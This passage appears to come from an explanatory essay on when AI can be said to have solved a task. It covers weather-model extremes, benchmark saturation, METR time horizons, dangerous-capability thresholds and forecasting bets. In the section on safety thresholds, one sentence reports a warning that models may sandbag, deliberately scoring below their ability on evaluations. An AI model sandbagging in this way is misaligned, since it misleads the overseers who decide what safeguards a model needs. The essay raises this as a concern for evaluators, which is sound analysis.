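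The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on ordinary weather, although Pangu-Weather did not for temperature. For record-breaking weather, the physics-based forecast was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme values in their training data.

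Testing forecasts only on extremes that occurred can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which the forecasts exceeded the old record, and counted false alarms as well as misses. The physics-based forecast still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the two kinds of forecast have different aims. GraphCast and similar models learn to predict an average of the possible outcomes, as in the 22 °C example, while a single physics-based run follows one possible course of the weather and can reach an extreme. ECMWF's own forecasts support this objection. On record heat, its single run had a much lower RMSE than its ensemble average, even though both used the same physics.

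Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. They included WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model trained to minimise the CRPS, and a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its past errors. For record temperatures, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't).

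| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS over ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, all temperatures | Improvement in Brier score, record heat | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast, operational version | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| ECMWF, uncorrected | – | – | 39–45% |

The improvements are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers lead times from half a day to five days. The simple correction achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's overall gain, so a comparison with the uncorrected ensemble exaggerates the advantage of learning. The corrected ensemble missed few records but predicted too many, and only about 72 occurred for every 100 it forecast.

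The results also depended on which dataset Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models clearly won against the operational analysis. Results against ERA5 were mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The learned models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days.

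This is good evidence that the best learned ensembles now forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, so the question remains open for those. Averaging may not explain all of the earlier result. Its effect should be small at the shortest lead times, when the possible outcomes are still close together, but Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap there.

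### The strongest cyclones

A local record may not be unfamiliar to a global model, since a temperature that breaks the record in London can be ordinary in Seville. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a stricter test by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained a learned model called FourCastNet on five sets of data, five times each:

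- all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015;
- the same data without any moment at which a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was present anywhere, which removed a quarter of the data;
- the same data with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept;
- two sets without strong cyclones in one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

The test covered 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Models trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980, and if a storm was already strong at the start of the forecast, they predicted that it would weaken. Models trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the amount of data was not the cause. All three kinds of model were about equally accurate on global weather,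 so an average score would not have revealed the failure.

Versions whose training data included strong cyclones from other oceans did much better, though usually not as well as those trained on the full data. AlphaFold 3 and its rivals likewise did better on new drug molecules when the protein was familiar. However, Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which is older than GenCast and gives a single forecast.

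Newer models predict the paths of real cyclones very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilistic forecasts of position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. These storms don't test extrapolation in the same way, because the model's training data included strong cyclones. WeatherNext 2 still underestimated peak winds, as GenCast did, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer to the operational analysis. Part of the learned models' error may come from ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones.

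### Success without a finishing mark

A GDT_TS of about 90 was a reason to call structure prediction for single protein chains solved. An ACC of 0.6 can't serve that purpose for weather forecasting, because almost any modern forecast exceeds it for tomorrow and none does for a particular day a month away. Some of ECMWF's other thresholds are even less suitable as tests of whether forecasting is solved. For rain, Haiden and colleagues report the lead time at which a skill score drops below 45%, a level ECMWF chose so that the drop would come after three or four days. The threshold is convenient for measuring progress, but nobody treats exceeding it as a sign that rain forecasting is solved.

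Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, but that limit is an imperfect mark for calling the task solved. Researchers can only estimate it, and it differs between a thunderstorm and a large area of high pressure. Reaching it would also not satisfy every user, because a city deciding whether to evacuate might need more warning than any forecast could give.

Beating the best physics-based system is easier to check, but that standard changes. ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved its physics-based scores by several percent, and the statistical correction shows how much the result depends on which version is used for comparison. Anyone who says that AI has solved weather forecasting therefore has to specify the variable, lead time and kind of event before the claim can be tested. The specific claim is then usually about relative skill. For instance, WeatherNext 2 predicted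 land temperatures three days ahead better than ECMWF's ensemble in 2022, but it can still underestimate cyclone winds.

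## Thresholds in tests of general-purpose AI models

Most tests of general-purpose AI models, which researchers call benchmarks, mark each task as a pass or a fail and report the share of passes. Such a benchmark therefore has two thresholds: the standard for passing one task, and the share of passes at which people call the whole benchmark solved.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p<sup>20</sup>.

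| Success on each step | Average number of correct steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

From the first row to the second, the model gains two correct steps and its score rises by 11 points. From the second row to the last, it gains slightly less than two steps, but its score rises by 70 points. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

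In 2022 several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in bigger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They gave arithmetic problems to versions of GPT-3 of different sizes. Accuracy jumped as the models got bigger when only a completely correct answer counted, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how close they were to the correct one. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

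This is good evidence that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump inside the model. But users often need the whole task done, and for them the jump in usefulness is real. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one serious bug may be useless. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead its general ranking of AI models. An all-or-nothing score is therefore more useful for deciding whether to give a model the work, though a partial score is better for anticipating progress.

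### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a statistical review, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), describe the method:

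1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times in all. It combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, so one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

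P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>]

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p, as METR (2026) notes:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln[P/(1 − P)], by 0.6, which makes β about 0.87. The table applies this slope to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column assumes that horizons double every six months and the slope stays the same.

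| Success rate | Horizon | Share of the 50% horizon | Wait until this horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 1 | None |
| 80% | 8 hours | About 1/5 | 14 months |
| 90% | 3 hours | About 1/13 | 22 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | About 1/200 | 46 months |

One person could say that this model does a week's work, and another could describe the same curve by saying that nobody should trust the model unchecked with any task longer than 12 minutes.

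The 99% figure depends heavily on the curve's shape. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same at every step, as in the 20-step example, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. The two curves agree at 50% but differ by a factor of three at 99%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task, but time-horizon curves can't. It cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, who concludes that the choice of curve barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast of high reliability.

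METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and even a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates.

A model with a 50% success rate overall can have very different chances of success on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

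### The newest horizons

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports METR's horizon estimates for several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, but with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the collection.

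METR had already tried to fix this. In January METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. By February METR's 2026 progress report described the new collection as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

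On 20 November METR published results from a collection of much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main figures: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the waits in the table above would shrink to about 8 months for 80% and 28 months for 99%. But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough label for the difficulty of the tasks.

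Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The November report added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the test designs useful. Faisal adds that a year earlier every model's designs were clearly below METR's standard, whereas Claude Opus 5.5's were now "borderline above the bar". The count of useful designs stayed at zero while the designs improved, as in the 20-step example.

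Companies have begun to publish AI success rates on their own staff's work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

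Fitting METR's type of curve to the 46% and 35% figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. He gets about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

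Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times professionals who are new to the task, while a company's estimate reflects staff who know the code. The same job may count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. Naam accepts that this difference could account for a gap of up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Messier work is a likely cause of the rest, since METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks. His comparison shows that nobody should use METR's measurements, even if they are correct, to estimate how much office work an agent can do unaided.

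### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark can be saturated without AI having solved it, although people often use "saturated" to mean "solved". In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model may still raise the scores.

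They measure how closely the leaders are bunched with an index from 0 to 1. If s<sub>1</sub> is the best score, s<sub>5</sub> the fifth best and n the number of questions, then

SE = √{[s<sub>1</sub>(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) + s<sub>5</sub>(1 − s<sub>5</sub>)] / √n}

index = exp{−[(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>)/SE]²}

SE is the size of gap that chance could easily produce. If the real gap is much smaller, the index is close to 1.

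*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a simpler rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated once any model scores 80%. The two methods can give very different results, as three invented benchmarks of 400 questions show.

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Akhtar and colleagues' index | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 0.86 (high) | Saturated |
| 95% | 80% | 0.11 (low) | Saturated |
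| 30% | 27% | 0.96 (very high) | Not saturated |

Under the 80% rule, the second benchmark counts as finished, although it still separates the leading models well. The index is highest for the third, which no model is close to solving. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this problem: they use the best observed score in place of the highest possible score, so the index can't distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which every model is stuck. Faulty answer keys can also hold scores down, as they did in the physics tests described earlier.

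Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, and 29 had an index of at least 0.7. That count depends on their choice to divide by √n rather than n in the formula, which they made so that benchmarks with huge numbers of questions don't dominate. With n, the first invented benchmark would score 0.05 instead of 0.86. When they used n on the real data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

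Deveci and Ataman found that by the summer of 2025, models had scored above 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024, and Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass 80% on many of these within a year or two.

Benchmarks with more questions tend to saturate more slowly, because random variation in scores obscures fewer of the differences between models. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to how quickly benchmarks saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues had only four secret benchmarks to compare.

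### Measuring beyond saturation

One way to keep measuring is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, so that a harder one takes over when an easier one saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

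Suppose α is 2 for two benchmarks, and a model scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. The harder benchmark must then be one unit more difficult. If a second model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, it is one unit more capable than the first, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easier benchmark.

Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new models appear. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't describe a model fully. They chose a single score for simplicity, and it predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithms.

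*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It found that a task one unit harder takes people about 2.3 times as long. The method can therefore use the record of which models solved a task to estimate how long it would take a person, without timing anyone. It gives a doubling time of about six months for the 50% horizon.

Both scales are least certain for the hardest tasks, where people most want to use them. If no model can solve a task, the data show that it is hard but not how hard. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of one cybersecurity benchmark for this reason. Ho and colleagues think their own difficulty estimates were too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

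Another approach is to compare how models solve tasks that they all get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this on past data. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They then collected correct answers to the same questions from the next half-year's models, with the full record of each model's work. A language model judged these records in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions.

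The predictions had less than a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that used scores alone. The baseline was weak because every new model had a perfect score on the chosen questions, so the researchers could only assign each one the older models' average. But the judge did find useful information in the records, since three other ways of reading them gave no reliable improvement over the baseline.

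The method's judges, calibrated on earlier models, underestimated the first models trained to reason at length before answering, which appeared in the data in early 2025. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the models' reasoning made the errors three to four times as large, and developers often don't release that reasoning. The method may help track gradual improvement, but relying on it to warn of a new kind of model would be risky.

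### How the setup changes a score

A language model can't take most of these tests by itself. It needs software called a scaffold to pass it the task, run its commands and return the results. The scaffold also determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can consult. METR picks a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks.

Whether a model meets a threshold can depend on the setup used to test it, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted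 by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It would therefore meet a 90% threshold with the adapted setup but not with the standard one.

The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, testers should use the same setup for all of them. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on the standard setup with a score of 79%, and it would be unfair to compare that score with the 100% Astra got on a different setup. To find out what a model can do at its best, testers should adapt the setup to it, as a determined user would. Neither kind of test measures ordinary use well. Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thinks can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

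### Thresholds that trigger safety measures

Leading AI developers have policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches one must have stronger protections, such as tighter security against theft or filters that block harmful requests. The developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with making known kinds and a higher one for help with making new kinds. In September 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report on the model's tests and risks), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning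 of a sudden change.

Nobody can test the dangerous capability directly, since that would mean helping someone build a weapon, so developers rely on substitutes. They ask models questions about laboratory work, have biologists probe them for dangerous advice, and run trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. The questions are cheap to run, but a model can answer them all without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. Trials come closer to testing the real concern, but they are slow and expensive.

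In one of the largest trials, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic material. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

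This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Participants succeeded by this measure only if they completed the whole set of tasks, as in the last column of the 20-step example, and so few did that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI hindering people slightly, having no effect or helping substantially. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than Opus 5.5, and its participants were novices, whereas the people most likely to attempt a new kind of weapon are experts.

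### Why it is harder to rule a capability out

One clear success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it that time, with that setup. If a model fails 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, by the usual 95% standard. After 300 failures it could still be 1%. A 10% success rate is too low for a user who needs reliable work, but someone who wants to do harm may be able to try again. Ten independent attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success. METR's 50% horizon is therefore the wrong threshold for judging whether a model could help someone do harm.

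Thresholds are also hard to judge because results depend on the setup. A tester who ran GPT-6.2 Astra only on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 would have underestimated it by 30 points. Criminals may find a better setup than the developer did, and they can keep looking after the test is over. Mowshowitz also warns that models may sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. When models did badly on questions about laboratory work, developers could argue that they knew too little to be dangerous. Developers can no longer argue this once models saturate the test by answering nearly all the questions correctly, even if the models are still of little practical help.

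A developer can apply stronger protections whenever it cannot rule out that a model has passed a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was past the threshold for stronger protections, but it applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out. The policy is cautious, but a developer could not follow it for every conceivable danger without treating every model as dangerous.

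In the case of Anthropic's threshold for AI research, the measured value was close to the threshold itself. According to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans stronger security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to check. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

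METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone raises a year's progress to about 1.8 years' worth, just short of the threshold of 2. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers a year earlier, so a comparison with research done without any AI would give a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because the range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold. The verdict depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it is below the threshold or its critics have to show that it is above.

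## Forecasting when a task will be solved

A forecast that AI will solve a task by a certain year requires the same five choices as a claim that AI has already solved it, plus a guess about how fast performance will improve. Protein structure prediction is a good field for checking such guesses, because CASP's scores show how fast performance improved.

### An expert's forecast

AlQuraishi made his forecast in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), in December 2018, just after the first AlphaFold had won CASP. He plotted the best groups' average GDT_TS in each round on the hardest targets, those with new folds. Scores were almost flat for about ten years, then rose between 2012 and 2016 as researchers learned to infer contacts from evolution. He took the average gain per round in those years as the normal pace. In 2018 the runner-up improved by almost exactly that amount, and AlphaFold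 by about 1.8 times as much. If the faster trend continued, he wrote, the average GDT_TS would reach about 85 in four years, and predicting a protein's overall shape could then be called solved.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he recalls two more expectations from 2018 that he had not published. He thought the median error would fall to about 4 Å by 2022, and that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 beat both expectations at the same contest in 2020, with a median error of 1.6 Å, although he had expected accurate predictions of overall shape and of fine detail to come years apart.

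His trend line had obvious weaknesses, and he pointed out most of them himself. He had measured the normal pace over only three contests, and including the flat decade before them would have made it much slower. The difficulty of the targets also varied between rounds. Above all, he saw no reason for the trend to continue without new ideas. Those came within two years, when DeepMind replaced AlphaFold 1's two-stage calculation with a single network, and a line fitted to older methods could not have shown how much that would help. He had also warned that people were leaving the 2018 conference too optimistic, because a company like DeepMind enters a field for the first time only once, but DeepMind's second entry made a bigger jump than its first.

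The forecast was much more accurate for the other teams. The runner-up's median error in 2020 was roughly 4 Å, so the rest of the field was about two years ahead of the forecast. The forecaster had estimated the field's pace and used it to predict the field's best result, which can depend on a single team. A forecast of the best result therefore needs a wider range than a forecast of the typical result.

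### Jumps and steady progress

In the autumn of 2021, two AI safety researchers argued over how often sudden jumps in AI capability happen. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, expects fairly smooth progress wherever many people are working on something valuable. He thinks that before anyone builds a very powerful system, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one and made money from it. He allows for jumps in small fields, but thinks they become rarer as investment grows.

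Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. One of his examples was AlphaFold, whose first version was a clear forerunner of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing experiments. He thought people can nearly always find some way in which progress was gradual, and that this does little to help them predict when its consequences will arrive.

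This disagreement is partly about which score to look at. Suppose a program's error halves at every contest and is the same for every residue in its models. The table shows the program's record in three ways.

| Contest | Error of every residue | GDT_TS | Good enough for a job that needs 1.5 Å? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 Å | 0 | No |
| 2 | 8 Å | 25 | No |
| 3 | 4 Å | 50 | No |
| 4 | 2 Å | 75 | No |
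| 5 | 1 Å | 100 | Yes |

Progress slows when measured in ångströms, because the error falls by 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, but it is steady in GDT_TS, at 25 points a contest. Someone with that job sees no change until the fifth contest. Christiano could cite the third column and Yudkowsky the fourth, and both would be right about the program.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether progress in the board game Go could have been predicted from earlier trends. Christiano compared programs by Elo rating, which measures a player's strength from the results of games. He put DeepMind's AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. After allowing for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, he estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule, up from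 five or six at the start of the conversation. Yudkowsky worried that people who already know the outcome can search for a measure that makes it look predictable.

But AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of the runner-up in both GDT_TS and ångströms, and AlQuraishi had been following the field's scores for years, so the choice of score doesn't explain away the jump. The result is good evidence that large jumps can happen in a field with about a hundred competing teams. It is weaker evidence against Christiano, whose claim is mainly about fields with far more money than structure prediction had in 2020.

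### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded forecasts on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students, so that neither could reinterpret the result afterwards. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the years from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

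They had taken the idea from an existing challenge, which required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make the question resolve No even if the capability existed, so they left the requirement out.

In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. He had agreed beforehand to score the bet in bits, which are logarithms of the ratio between the two forecasts:

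Yudkowsky's credit if an AI won gold = log<sub>2</sub>(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if none did = log<sub>2</sub>(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit means that an observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano on such questions. Commenters thought even that was too much for a forecast neither man had spent much time on. Christiano added that the bet was weak evidence about jumps in general, because few people had been working on AI for mathematical proofs and there was no trend to break.

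The gold medal also depended on which problems the organisers happened to choose. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, but the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano had foreseen that some years' problems would suit machines and that an AI would have four yearly chances to meet an easy set. The 2025 result therefore favoured Yudkowsky on the gold-medal threshold and Christiano on the hardest-problem threshold.

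### Three questions about proteins

Forecasting websites collect probabilities on questions with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling each question. Three questions about proteins show that these criteria can test something quite different from what people want to know.

In *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), the website Metaculus asked whether a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win the main category at the 2022 round of CASP. The combined forecast of the 127 participants was 90%. The question resolved No because DeepMind did not enter. Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) describes a contest still heavily influenced by DeepMind's program, AlphaFold, which other researchers were building on.

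The chance that Alphabet would win was the chance that it would enter multiplied by the chance that it would win if it entered, so a 90% forecast made sense only if both were at least 90%. An essay that Metaculus published before the contest considered the two separately. Its author expected an Alphabet entry to win but gave only an even chance that Alphabet would enter, since DeepMind had already had its publicity and might prefer to work on drug discovery. The essay's overall forecast was 40%. Alphabet did not win, so the essay's penalty under the Brier score for a single event was 0.16, and the crowd's, for its 90% forecast, was 0.81.

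The essay also suggested that CASP might drop or change its main category. In March 2022 the organisers announced plans to add RNA, drug-like molecules and flexible proteins, and proposed removing some older categories (notice reposted by forum user boboviz, 2022). The core of the test remained, but a forecasting question about one of the removed categories would have had no answer.

Metaculus had also asked whether there would be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031. From early 2019 forecasters gave this a chance of more than 80%. In October 2025 the forecast was 99% but the question was still unresolved, almost five years after CASP's organisers had called the problem solved for single chains. AlphaFold 2 apparently did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough.

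A small difference in a forecasting question's wording can change how it resolves. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 on all targets but, according to DeepMind's announcement, 87.0 on the hardest category. A question that required a median of 90 on all targets would have resolved Yes in 2020, while one that required the same median on the hardest targets would have stayed open.

The early forecast also doesn't show that the crowd expected AlphaFold 2 by 2020. It gave an 80% chance of a breakthrough in the twelve years from 2019 to 2030. If the chance was the same every year, that implies only about 24% for the first two years, so someone could have made this forecast and still been surprised in 2020.

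The third question comes from a market where people bet play money, *Will the protein folding problem be essentially solved before 2040?* The price implied a 69% chance in July 2025. The title says "essentially solved", but the text below it says "completely solved" and sets three main conditions:

- Scientists must understand the folding mechanism in detail, including the intermediate stages and the cell's helper proteins.
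- They must have rules that predict a structure from the amino acid sequence alone, so a program that needs an alignment would not be enough.
- A program must reach a mean GDT_TS of at least 95 on a representative set of proteins of varying size, complexity and function.

There must also be a public report, a peer-reviewed paper, confirmation by two independent groups and a successful practical use. A trader's comment suggests that GPT-4 wrote the text.

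If the paired crystal structures described earlier were scored against each other, 95 would be near the top of their range, and AlQuraishi regards scores above 95 as within experimental accuracy. So for rigid proteins with good crystals, the market requires predictions to agree with an experiment about as well as a second experiment would.

A representative set would contain other proteins too. If a tenth of them were flexible and scored 50, the rest would need to average 100. The best group in CASP's 2024 round averaged 87.6, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most single-chain predictions are already near the measurement ceiling. So the condition can probably be met on a set chosen to exclude flexible and poorly measured proteins, but probably not on a fair sample of proteins in nature. The text is ambiguous about which kind of set counts.

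A price of 69% looks too high for all of these conditions together. Each condition is at least as likely as all of them combined, so traders who believed the price would have to give the score of 95 alone at least a 69% chance. If the three main conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 88%. But the market's creator may use discretion, so traders may be betting on a lenient judgment rather than the conditions as written.

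### How definitions move dates

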